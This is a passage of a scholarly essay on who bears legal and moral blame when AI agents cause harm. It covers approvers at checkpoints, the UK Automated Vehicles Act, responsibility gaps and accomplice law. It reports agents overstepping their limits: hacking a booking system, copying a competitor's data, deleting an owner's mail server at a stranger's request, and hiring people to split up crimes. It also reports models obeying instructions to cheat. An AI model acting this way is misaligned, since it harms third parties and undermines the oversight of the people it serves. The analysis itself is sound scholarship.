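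Kolt proposes a different test for allocating liability, based on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Relevant evidence would include access to safety test results, the ability to change the agent's design or operation, and technical and financial means. Kolt also draws on American agency law, under which a principal (the person who appoints an agent) is liable for harm caused by their own negligence in selecting, training or supervising the agent. Kolt does not claim that agency law applies directly to AI, but suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

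The part of this test about prevention works well for the two firms, since the one that switched off the checks could easily have kept them. The part about resources is harder to defend as an account of responsibility, because a rich company may be a convenient source of compensation without having done anything wrong.

### Levels that change during a task

A rule based on levels also requires an agent to have a definite level, but Mukherjee and Chang (2025) argue in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* that an agent's autonomy changes. They call it stochastic because the same request can lead to different steps, dynamic because earlier exchanges influence later ones, and fluid because the agent's independence varies with the context. In one of their examples, two researchers ask the same agent about climate policy. One gets a report based on economic modelling and the other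 gets one on political feasibility, because the agent found different sources. An agent may also use sources that contradict the user's explicit instructions.

According to Mukherjee and Chang, this undermines both the user's control over the result and the maker's ability to foresee how people will use the agent. They imagine a contract-drafting agent that adapts to its user until it is making financial forecasts. When a forecast goes badly wrong, the maker can say the agent was never meant for forecasting, and the user can say it seemed capable of it. Mukherjee and Chang suggest rules that rely less on tracing each contribution, such as strict liability for the developers of certain high-risk agents, wider liability for organisations that deploy agents, or no-fault compensation schemes.

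Their argument is conceptual, and much of it concerns authorship and invention, where human and machine contributions can blend within a single sentence or design. Actions are often easier to trace. A log can record that an agent used a password at 14:05 and that nobody approved it until 14:40, but not who thought of a metaphor. The GTG-1002 campaign supports a narrower conclusion, that a single autonomy level cannot describe a long job, although assigning a level to each step often can.

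Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", for which an independent body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate, given its tools and surroundings. A change to either could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it. If an agent exceeded its certified level, a court could ask who had allowed it to, although the certificate would not establish how autonomous the agent had been at a given moment.

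### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 ties criminal liability to what a vehicle is doing at a given moment. Parliament adopted a single legal threshold and two modes of use, so Interface's description of the Act as using levels of autonomy is only loosely true. The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommended the legislation, deliberately did not tie their tests to an SAE level.

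Great Britain's threshold is the self-driving test, which a vehicle passes if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. In "user-in-charge" mode, a person in the vehicle may have to take over, which JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* compares to SAE level 3. In "no-user-in-charge" mode, which it compares to levels 4 and 5, nobody on board needs to be ready to drive.

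A user-in-charge is a person who is in an authorised vehicle, with its self-driving feature switched on, and who could take control but is not doing so. That person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the user is not guilty. The immunity has four main exceptions:

- the vehicle has issued a "transition demand", which tells the user to take control, and the time for responding has run out;
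- the user voluntarily leaves the vehicle where it is illegally parked;
- the vehicle has used a road without payment of a required toll;
- the feature is running outside its authorised places or conditions because the user deliberately tampered with the vehicle, or knows that somebody else did.

For other purposes, the law still treats the user-in-charge as the driver. A defendant who relies on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition demand had expired.

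Each authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer. The regulatory part of the Act gives this company general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. The company must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. The rules for transition demands must aim to ensure that the user can perceive the demand and has enough time to respond, that the vehicle drives safely in the meantime, and that it copes safely if nobody takes over. If an offence results from the vehicle's failure to cope, the user keeps the immunity even though the time to respond has run out.

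Under the Act, the driver's guilt for driving offences does not pass to the company, although Interface states that the company becomes directly liable for them. When a car breaks traffic rules while driving itself, the company faces regulatory sanctions instead of prosecution. Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation* lists compliance notices, orders for redress and fines among these sanctions. The company's main criminal exposure is for giving the government false safety information or withholding information it has required, which carries up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. Senior managers who consented to or connived in the basic offence are also guilty of it.

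No court has yet considered any of this. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. In June, the minister Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the government would submit the statement for approval in 2027. CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects the Act to be fully in operation in the second half of that year.

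### What carries over when the user chose the goal

The immunity covers only how a vehicle drives, so a robber who rides to a bank in a self-driving car is still guilty of the robbery. Even a generous version of the Act for AI agents would not protect GTG-1002's operators or the sales manager who sent an agent to get a competitor's customer list, because the crime was their purpose in using the agents.

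The Act is more useful to someone who chose a lawful goal and whose agent pursued it unlawfully, such as the Australian who wanted a place in a fitness class. But goal and method are harder to separate for an agent than for a car, whose destination has almost no bearing on whether it should speed. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, a goal that pressures the agent to cut corners. The more a goal invites unlawful methods, the weaker the user's claim to have chosen only the goal.

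A user-in-charge can also rely on a public authority's judgment that the vehicle is safe with nobody watching. Interface acknowledges that AI agents have no comparable authorisation scheme. Authorisation for a car covers specified places and conditions, while a general-purpose agent may draft emails and move money on the same day. Without such a scheme, users have much less reason to assume that they can safely look away, and immunity would be hard to justify.

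Several of the company's duties would carry over more easily, because they do not depend on the user's innocence. Providers could have to disclose what they know about an agent's failures, keep it within the conditions they tested it for, and record its mode at each moment. From January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, British rules will restrict the marketing of driver-assistance systems as self-driving. A similar rule could stop a provider from advertising an agent as fully autonomous while its terms require the user to check everything.

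A transition demand resembles a checkpoint, but it gives the user much more information and control. The user gets a warning and time to prepare, can see the road, and takes over the whole task of driving. An approver usually gets one decision and a summary that the agent wrote. Treating the approver as the driver from then on would assume more control than approving one step provides.

The timing rule is a better model. A user who ignores a transition demand becomes liable for what happens after the deadline, but not for how the car drove before it. By the same rule, approving a step would not by itself make someone answerable for what the agent had already done. In the contacts example, the agent had already copied the competitor's list when it asked the clerk for permission to import it. Giving permission could make the clerk responsible for the import, but not for the copying.

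## Moral responsibility for steps nobody reviewed

If the clerk who approved the import is not to blame for the copying that came before it, a court can sometimes order compensation without deciding whether anyone else is. Moral blame is less flexible because it should reflect what a particular person did and understood.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone for a harm. The control condition requires that the person's conduct helped cause the harm, in a way that was up to them. The knowledge condition requires that they understood enough of what they were doing, or were at fault for not understanding it.

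Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions and stops after every 400 to ask for approval, each time with a summary that mentions ten of them. An approver who reads all five summaries has seen 50 actions, or 2.5% of the work. They control more than that 2.5%, because refusing at the first checkpoint would prevent the remaining 1,600 actions. But their control is crude, because they can stop the job but not steer it, and they cannot prevent the first 400 actions.

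The knowledge condition is harder to meet. The approver knows that 1,950 actions went unread but may not know that any of them was wrong. That ignorance excuses them only if they had no good reason to look further. The clerk who noticed a competitor's account numbers had a reason, and the clerk with the bland summary probably did not.

Reviewing more of an agent's steps would not always reveal harm. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. Over a week it declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. Most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader would object to that pattern at once, but no single refusal reveals it, so someone who carefully approved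 each one could still miss the harm.

An approver may also lack a real choice. In *Don't blame me*, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Six possible actions appeared each time, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them available. The last emergency always ended in a crash. People with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, but feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four or six.

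Those offered one action could still take it or reject it, the only options at many agent checkpoints. Participants rejected everything in under 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. Refusing an agent's request is a more meaningful choice when it leaves things as they were, as it would if the clerk refused the import. A person has almost no choice when the agent has already created an emergency and proposes the only way out.

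### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". He held that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and broadly predict its behaviour. A machine that learns keeps changing after its makers finish it, so neither they nor its operator can predict what it will do. On his view, this means that none of them is responsible for its actions, and the machine cannot be responsible either. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept harms that the traditional idea of responsibility could not cover.

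People can be responsible for a harm even if they could not predict its details. Someone who lets their aggressive dog run loose cannot predict whom it will bite, but is still to blame for the bite. Similarly, the Australian who wanted a place in a fitness class may not have foreseen that his agent would hack the booking system, but he could still be to blame if he should have foreseen that it might do something improper. Whether he should have depends on what users can be expected to know about agents, which changes as incidents become public.

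The dog example relies on an idea philosophers call tracing. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of a crash, but is to blame because of the earlier decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give a case closer to delegation in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. People who settle an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because they knew the method was random and chose it anyway. Likewise, whoever decided to let the agent take 400 actions between checkpoints may be to blame for the steps nobody reviewed.

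Tracing has two limits. First, the earlier decision must itself have been careless or wrong, and handing a routine task to a well-tested agent is not much like drinking before driving. Second, someone else may have made that decision. The clerk did not choose the agent, its permissions or the number of checkpoints, so responsibility traces back to whoever did.

Baum and colleagues try to close the responsibility gap without requiring proof of fault. They distinguish blame from answerability, the duty to explain and justify one's conduct. On their account, people who delegate work to an agent must answer for the harm it does, even if they did nothing wrong, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. The research leader would have to change the agent's instructions and would owe the neglected students an explanation, but would not necessarily deserve their anger.

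This seems right about what the students are owed, and it gives the person who delegates a reason to look for harmful patterns afterwards. But it closes only part of the gap Matthias described, because someone who thinks a serious harm calls for blame will not be satisfied with an explanation from a person who was not at fault.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where many governments agreed that people should keep control over the use of force but not on what such control meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a person can be "in the loop" and still have too little information, or too few options, to influence what matters, for example if they press a button whenever a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

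The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would behave differently if either were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with software that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly in photographs. Researchers realised that it was detecting snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

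An approver can fail in the same way. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, someone who approves everything is right 99% of the time, but their answer doesn't depend on whether the request is harmless. We can apply the tracking condition to a checkpoint by asking whether the approver would have refused a wrong request. The clerk with the bland summary fails this test, because the request was wrong and the clerk approved it.

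The system as a whole might still meet the condition without an approver. If the agent refused to enter private systems, or access rules kept it out, its behaviour would depend on the right reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly allow this, since the reasons can be those of designers or lawmakers as well as those of the operator. They also accept that a system under meaningful human control can serve bad ends, and the GTG-1002 operators may have had a good deal of such control.

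The tracing condition extends the drunk-driver idea to several people and a machine. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), the condition requires that the system's behaviour and possible effects be traceable to a "proper moral and technical understanding" in at least one person who designs or interacts with it. A checkpoint guarantees that a person is present, but that person may lack this understanding. An engineer who set the agent's permissions and knows how it tends to fail could satisfy the condition without approving any steps.

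A few checkpoints can therefore contribute to both conditions, but only if the approver understands what might go wrong, has evidence besides the agent's own account, and can refuse in time to make a difference. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a pilot has a duty before take-off to check, or have others check, that the aircraft's systems will allow safe flying. A pilot who could have done so and did not may be to blame for a later collision, even if the controls made it impossible to avoid. By analogy, people who agree to be approvers should ask what they will be able to see. If an employer gives them two-line summaries and tells them to keep up, the employer deserves much of the blame for what they miss.

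### The person nearest the failure

In practice, people may blame the approver anyway. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the sudden return to manual flying.

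Early experiments on cars supported the worry. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people about crashes in which a car under shared human and machine control killed a pedestrian. When both the human and the machine had made errors, people put less blame on the machine. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore be too lenient about faulty AI in cars, and suggested that national safety rules might work better than lawsuits.

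Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people blame a driver less when the driver could hardly have intervened. They gave each of 250 participants one of five stories in which a car drove itself for a long time, suddenly prompted the driver to take over, and crashed. The driver had been paying attention in one story and, in the other four, had been looking at a screen or daydreaming for a shorter or longer time.

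Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but they did not blame the driver less. On a 100-point scale, they rated the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. They blamed drivers who daydreamed about as much as drivers who read the news. They may have regarded the distraction itself as the driver's fault, in which case being less able to prevent the crash would be no excuse. But mind-wandering is a predictable result of hours of uneventful supervision, as it is for someone answering their fiftieth approval prompt.

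The effect also appears in banking scenarios. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues report four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. They described a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake, such as unfairly rejecting loan applicants, without indicating which member had caused it. Participants held a human team member 7 to 14 points more responsible, out of 100, when the other member was an AI system than when it was a person, even when they imagined being that team member. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to a belief that AI has less autonomy than a person. They did not register their analyses in advance, but the result was similar in all four studies.

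*Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* draws on the legal philosophers von Hirsch and Simester to explain what is wrong with blaming people for accidents they could not have prevented. It argues that when a state officially condemns someone, it makes a claim about them, and that claim should be true. The same applies to an employer that dismisses a clerk for "approving" a theft. Blaming the clerk also has a practical drawback, because it leaves the agent's permissions unchanged.

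### The agent as an excuse

The opposite worry is that people may explain away harm by saying that "the system decided", as the 2026 article *Rethinking personhood and agency* warns. Some experiments suggest that others would partly accept this excuse.

*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026) covers the situation closest to an approver's. Liu and Li asked 300 people about a legal decision that went wrong because it gave too little weight to mitigating evidence. In the first version, AI only searched documents and the human reviewer made the recommendation. In the second, AI made the recommendation, and the reviewer could inspect the evidence and change the recommendation. In the third, AI did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming.

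On a seven-point scale, the reviewer's responsibility rating fell from 5.56 to 4.44 and then 3.87, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 and then 4.76. Because the reviewer's authority shrank as the AI's work grew, the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes. All participants were aged 18 to 35 and came from one city.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes a study in which about 160 people read one of three stories about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. The stories differed in who chose the crime. Participants rated separately how much blame the user and the AI deserved, so both could receive 100.

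| Who chose what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

People blamed users much more when the users chose the crime, but setting a lawful goal made almost no difference, since users who had set no goal received about the same rating. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles in the second story, so that an AI asked for money and a person chose to hack, the person's blame rose to about 94. People also blamed the AI when it chose the crime, but less than they blamed a person for the same choice.

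These results are easier to reconcile with the crumple zone if people judge others by their assigned role. The driver's job was to take over, and people blamed the driver for failing to do so. The reviewer in the third version was assigned to catch procedural errors, and the mistake was of another kind. If so, others may judge an approver more by title and instructions than by what the approver could see, though no experiment here tested this directly.

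The excuse may also tempt people before they act. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people one cent per point for the die rolls they reported. The ten rolls shown on a screen were worth 35 cents in total, but reporting ten sixes would earn 60. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine report them, using one of three ways to instruct it.

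| How people made the report | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those offered a machine could decline it, and the figures for those who delegated were nearly the same. Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that a vague instruction lets people profit from dishonesty without spelling it out. Someone who turns a dial towards profit has only expressed a preference, while writing "if the die shows 1, report 6" states the lie explicitly.

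The 15% figure probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers counted only one of the dial's seven settings as honest, so a person who moved it one notch from "accuracy" counted as a partial cheat. But the result held when they changed the labels and when they measured the size of the false reports instead. It is also unclear whether people seek out vagueness as cover. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when the instructions could be vague, but about half delegated whichever method they were offered.

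When people gave instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and in the die-roll task they asked no more of it from machines than from other people. But the machines were more likely to obey. Across the die-roll task and a tax-reporting task, human agents told to cheat fully did so roughly 25 to 40% of the time, although refusing cost them money, while the AI models did so roughly 60 to 95% of the time. Those models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, a person who replaces a human assistant with a compliant agent loses someone who might have refused, so they have more reason to be careful about what they ask for.

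These experiments weaken an approver's defence that "I only set the goal". A sales manager who tells an agent to "get me 4,000 contacts by Friday, I don't mind how" knows less about the theft than one who names the competitor, but keeping the instruction vague to avoid knowing is itself a ground for blame. The law has a similar idea in wilful blindness. This ground does not apply to a user who gives the same instruction because they lack the expertise to give a better one.

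### Whether blame has a fixed total

Both worries assume that the more blame the agent gets, the less the approver gets. People often reason this way. When Carro and Lagnado added the company that had developed the AI to their stories, the user's ratings fell and the AI's hardly changed. In another experiment, they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. In the version where the AI chose the crime, participants rated the user's blame at 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system. The two groups were recruited in separate rounds, but a gap that large is hard to defend as a moral judgment, because the user had done exactly the same thing in both cases.

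In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz gives a reason to reject a fixed total of blame. One of his examples is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, which involved so many aircraft that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the destruction. If blame depended on the difference each person made, no crew member would bear much of it. Kutz argues that people are accountable for a collective wrong because they intentionally took part in it, so adding participants does not reduce anyone's accountability. On this view, a GTG-1002 operator who took over at the fifth decision, knowing what the campaign was, could be accountable for the break-ins alongside the colleague who had chosen the targets.

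Baum and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering each party's duties. A provider should supply an agent that people can oversee, a deployer should appoint a competent overseer, and the person who delegates should set suitable limits. Each can fail in their duty regardless of what the others do, so Baum and colleagues describe an "abundance" of responsibility rather than a gap. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a laboratory trial, in which an agent deleted its owner's mail server at someone else's request. Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with the person who asked, the agent, the owner who had not restricted access, the developers who gave the agent unrestricted control of the machine, or the company that trained the model. All of them except the agent could be at fault.

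All four people can be to blame without each being fully to blame. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. It depends on how bad the wrong was, how freely and knowingly the person contributed, how much the contribution mattered, and how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. The sales manager scores highly on all of these. The clerk who suspected a theft contributed just as much by approving the import, but knew less and did not share the wrongdoer's purpose. On this view, several people can be gravely at fault and still differ in how much they are to blame.

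Kutz's approach is harder to apply to the clerk who saw only the bland summary. That clerk intentionally took part in the company's work but not in a theft. If taking part in the work were enough for complicity, every employee would be complicit in whatever a colleague's agent did. It therefore seems better to conclude that the clerk is not complicit at all.

Other people's roles also seem to affect how much someone is at fault. A clerk who knows that a security team checks every import can reasonably check less carefully than one who is the only safeguard. If the import goes wrong, the first clerk is less at fault because the team's role changed what the clerk ought to have done, not because the team took a share of a fixed amount of blame. A clerk who merely assumes that somebody else is checking has a much weaker excuse.

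If blame does not have to add up to a fixed total, there may be cases where nobody is to blame. Suppose the provider tested the agent well, the deployer limited its access sensibly, and the clerk read the summary carefully, but the agent still copied the competitor's list by a route that nobody could reasonably have expected. The competitor has suffered a wrong that would have been a crime if a person had committed it, and may be entitled to compensation and an explanation. But looking for someone to blame would be a mistake, and the clerk who clicked "approve" would probably be the person blamed.

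## Is the approver a principal or an accomplice?

The sales manager who planned the theft of the customer list is to blame for it, but a prosecutor would still have to say what crime the manager committed. The AI agent copied the list, while the manager only gave it an instruction and approved some steps. If a human employee had knowingly copied the list, the manager could be an accomplice to the employee's crime. An AI agent cannot commit a crime, so the manager cannot be its accomplice.

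### Why an accomplice needs a guilty principal

Lawyers call an accomplice's liability derivative because it depends on someone else's offence. The US federal aiding and abetting statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2(a), requires two guilty parties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* (2020). Prosecutors must prove that someone completed the offence, but they need not name or convict that person. In *Standefer v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a defendant could be guilty of aiding a principal who had been acquitted.

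That flexibility doesn't help with an AI agent, because an unnamed or acquitted principal is still someone who could have committed the crime, whereas an agent's conduct is an offence only if the law attributes it to a person. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, makes the same point about war crimes and other atrocities.

### Innocent agency

The law has long held people responsible for crimes they commit through someone who is not guilty. In *Michael*, an English case of 1840, a mother gave her baby's nurse poison and said it was medicine. The nurse didn't use it, but the nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder because the law treated the boy's act as her own.

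The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Innocent agency* uses this case to explain section 11.3 of Australia's Criminal Code, which works in four steps:

1. The defendant has the state of mind that the offence requires.
2. The defendant "procures" the conduct of another person, which means intentionally causing it.
3. The court asks whether that conduct, together with anything the defendant did, would have been an offence if the defendant had done all of it.
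4. If so, the defendant is guilty as though they had.

Under these steps, the sales manager's liability doesn't depend on finding the agent guilty. The manager wanted the list, caused the agent to take it, and would have committed an offence by taking it personally.

The third step allows a court to combine the actions of two parties. In one of the Department's examples, a fraudster posts a false order for goods and sends an unwitting person to collect them. The fraudster's deception and the other person's collection of the goods make up a single offence. A court could combine an approver's clicks and an agent's actions in the same way.

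The same step limits section 11.3 when an offence applies only to public officials. An outsider who forces an official to commit the act escapes liability under that section, because the outsider could not have committed the offence personally. American federal law appears to close this loophole. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), a person is punishable as a principal if they wilfully cause an act that would be an offence "if directly performed by him or another". The Congressional Research Service explains that this rule needs only one guilty party, who must cause the act intentionally and have the intent that the underlying offence requires.

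The Model Penal Code has a third version in section 2.06(2)(a), which several states, including Pennsylvania, have adopted. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Liability for conduct of another; complicity* makes a person accountable for conduct if, with the state of mind the offence requires, they cause "an innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in it. An "irresponsible" person here is someone the law does not hold responsible, such as a small child.

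### Whether software can be an innocent agent

Legislators wrote these rules with deceived or incapable people in mind, and their wording fits software unevenly.

| Rule | What the defendant has to cause | Does it cover software? |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Criminal Code, section 11.3 | "conduct of another person" | Doubtful |
| Model Penal Code, section 2.06(2)(a) | Conduct by "an innocent or irresponsible person" | Doubtful |
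| 18 U.S.C. § 2(b) | "an act to be done" | More likely |

The *Model Penal Code* defines "person" to include human beings and, where relevant, corporations and unincorporated associations, but does not mention machines. The federal rule does not require the intermediary to be a person, and the official note in the United States Code's *Principals* (2011) refers to "an innocent agent or instrumentality". Congress added the rule in 1948, so it would not have had AI in mind, but "instrumentality" is a natural word for software.

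There may be no need to stretch the doctrine of innocent agency. Coco argues that an AI system is literally an instrument, so the person who uses it is a direct perpetrator, as if they had pulled a trigger. On this view the manager is an ordinary principal. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, also think direct liability is right for a mere tool, but they consider innocent agency more suitable if an AI is autonomous enough to break the chain of causation between the user and the harm, as a child's act might.

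Coco's view seems better for current agents. A person's free and informed choice can break the chain of causation because the law holds that person responsible for it, and no court treats software that way. Similarly, a court would convict a thief who trained a dog to fetch wallets without asking whether the dog was a "person". As Coco points out, the choice of theory rarely matters, because the human is a perpetrator under both. But neither theory settles who is using the tool when one person sets the goal and another approves the steps.

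### What kind of act an approval is

The criminal lawyer J. C. Smith, quoted by the Attorney-General's Department, wrote that procuring a crime requires causation but no meeting of minds, abetting and counselling require a meeting of minds but no causation, and aiding requires actual assistance. An AI agent has no mind in the legal sense, so a person who approves its next step can't be counselling or encouraging it, and can only be causing what it does.

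Causation is easy to show if the agent would not have taken the step without the person's click, even if the click took two seconds. It is harder to show if the agent would have continued anyway, for example because the software treated ten minutes of silence as consent.

Approval may also encourage another person, such as the manager who planned the theft, if that person learns that a colleague has approved it. Very little encouragement may be enough to make someone an accomplice. Under the English Court of Appeal's decision in *R v Giannetto* (1997), if a killer told a husband of a plan to kill the husband's wife, a reply of "oh goody" would make the husband an accomplice.

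Failing to stop an action is different from approving it. At level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's automation scale, the machine announces an action and goes ahead unless a person stops it. Someone who stays silent has omitted to act, and under the Model Penal Code an omission is criminal only if the offence says so or the law imposes a duty to act. Delaware's similar rule for accomplices, reproduced by PocketLaw, can make someone an accomplice if they have a legal duty to prevent an offence and fail to make a proper effort to do so, intending to promote or facilitate it. An employer's instruction to monitor the agent may not create such a duty.

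Two approvers who both want a theft to succeed could be in different legal positions because one had to click "approve" and the other only had to not click "stop". This legal difference is hard to justify morally. It also gives organisations that want clear accountability a reason to require explicit approval for serious steps, although people may still click without reading.

An approval can also come too late to count as aiding an offence. According to the Congressional Research Service, aid generally has to come before or during the offence. Someone who helps afterwards may be an accessory after the fact, a separate and less serious crime that requires knowing about the offence and helping the offender avoid arrest, trial or punishment. But an offence can continue after it seems to be over. Federal bank robbery includes "carrying away" the money, so several courts have treated getaway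 drivers as aiders of the robbery itself. Similarly, if GTG-1002's agent had copied data to a machine still inside the victim's network, an operator who then approved the removal of the data could have been taking part in a theft still in progress.

### The approver who joins midway

If the sales manager sets the goal and a clerk approves the steps, whether each is a principal or an accomplice depends on who knows about the theft and wants it to succeed.

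| Who knows and wants the theft | The manager | The clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Only the manager | Principal | Not guilty |
| Both | Principal | Accomplice to the manager, and perhaps a principal for the steps approved |
| Only the clerk | Not guilty | Principal for the steps approved |
| Neither | Not guilty of an offence that requires intent | Not guilty of an offence that requires intent |

In the first case, the use of software does not prevent innocent agency from applying, because the manager also uses a person, the clerk, by causing them to approve a theft unwittingly. Under the Australian rule, prosecutors would have to prove that the manager procured the clerk's conduct, but not that the clerk was innocent.

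In the second case, the clerk is an accomplice to the manager rather than to the agent. Under the federal rule, the clerk's contribution can be small and need not advance every element of the offence, so one approval could be enough. But the clerk must know about the crime early enough to be able to back out. (How much an approver has to know is a separate question.)

Being junior is a weak defence. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts and prosecutors sometimes spare victims, customers and subordinates who are much less culpable than the main offender, but that they spare subordinates less readily than victims or customers.

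Under these rules, liability could also differ among GTG-1002's operators. Someone who took over at the fifth decision could be a principal for what they then approved, but could not have aided a break-in that was already complete. Under Kutz's account of complicity, people are accountable for a collective wrong they knowingly join, so that operator may be morally accountable for the earlier break-in even if not legally liable for it.

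### People whom an agent hires

An AI agent can also itself recruit people into a scheme. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines "taskers", people whom an agent hires through online labour platforms to do physical jobs. On RentAHuman, a site built for this purpose, an agent advertised for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi in Barcelona. An agent could divide a crime into jobs that each look as harmless as this one. A tasker who knew nothing of the larger plan would be what the law calls an innocent agent, but one who suspected it and chose not to ask might be guilty.

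In the first of three scenarios in Krook's introduction, a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime to achieve it. For instance, an agent told to make a lot of money sets up a pyramid scheme and hires people to form the company and organise meetings. Krook concludes that neither the user nor the developer is guilty, because neither intended a crime. A checkpoint could change that, because a user who saw and approved the plan for the pyramid scheme could no longer claim to have chosen only a lawful goal.

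In the second scenario, the user is anonymous, so investigators cannot tell what the user asked for or whether the agent departed from it. Krook warns that the authorities may be tempted to pursue the taskers because they are the only identifiable people. In the third, a user starts a team of agents that instruct other agents and hire taskers. A user who intended the crime is still guilty, but each extra intermediary makes that intent harder to prove.

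Krook's full analysis adds a deliberate criminal and a group of users, which makes five scenarios with four parties in each. Of the 20 outcomes, Krook finds that the party is clearly liable in one, that liability depends on matters such as knowledge or negligence in ten, and that the party is not liable in nine. This count makes the responsibility gap look bigger than it is. Five of the nine concern the AI agent, counted once in each scenario, and another concerns the anonymous user, whom a court could convict if the police found them, so only three remain. There is also no gap when one party is not liable but another in the same scenario is.

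Krook proposes closing the gap with strict liability for users and taskers where the risks of AI agents are common knowledge. Courts could then convict people much like the clerk who was given the bland summary. Abbott and Sarch have "serious reservations" about strict criminal liability for individuals because it can punish people who did nothing wrong.

### When the agent goes further than the approval

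Suppose the manager approves copying a competitor's customer list, and the agent also deletes the competitor's files. American law has two rules that can make someone guilty of a further crime they did not plan. Some courts apply the doctrine of natural and probable consequences, under which a person who intentionally helps with one crime is also guilty of a second, reasonably foreseeable crime that the main offender commits. Members of a conspiracy can also be guilty of foreseeable crimes that other members commit to further the scheme.

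Both rules require a further crime by another person. The agent's deletion of the files is not a crime of its own, and the manager cannot conspire with software, because conspiracy requires an agreement between people. Gabriel Hallevy, a legal scholar who favours criminal liability for AI, applies the "natural and probable consequences" label to AI users anyway. Abbott and Sarch call that odd, because the doctrine normally applies to someone who is already an accomplice. Coco raises a similar objection to using "extended joint criminal enterprise", a doctrine from the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal that covers foreseeable crimes outside a common plan.

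A prosecutor would therefore have to ask what the manager intended or foresaw about the deletion. If the offence requires intent to destroy data, approving the copying is not enough. If recklessness is enough, the manager may be guilty for seeing the risk and carrying on. This approach seems fairer than borrowing a rule about accomplices, because it judges the manager on their own state of mind.

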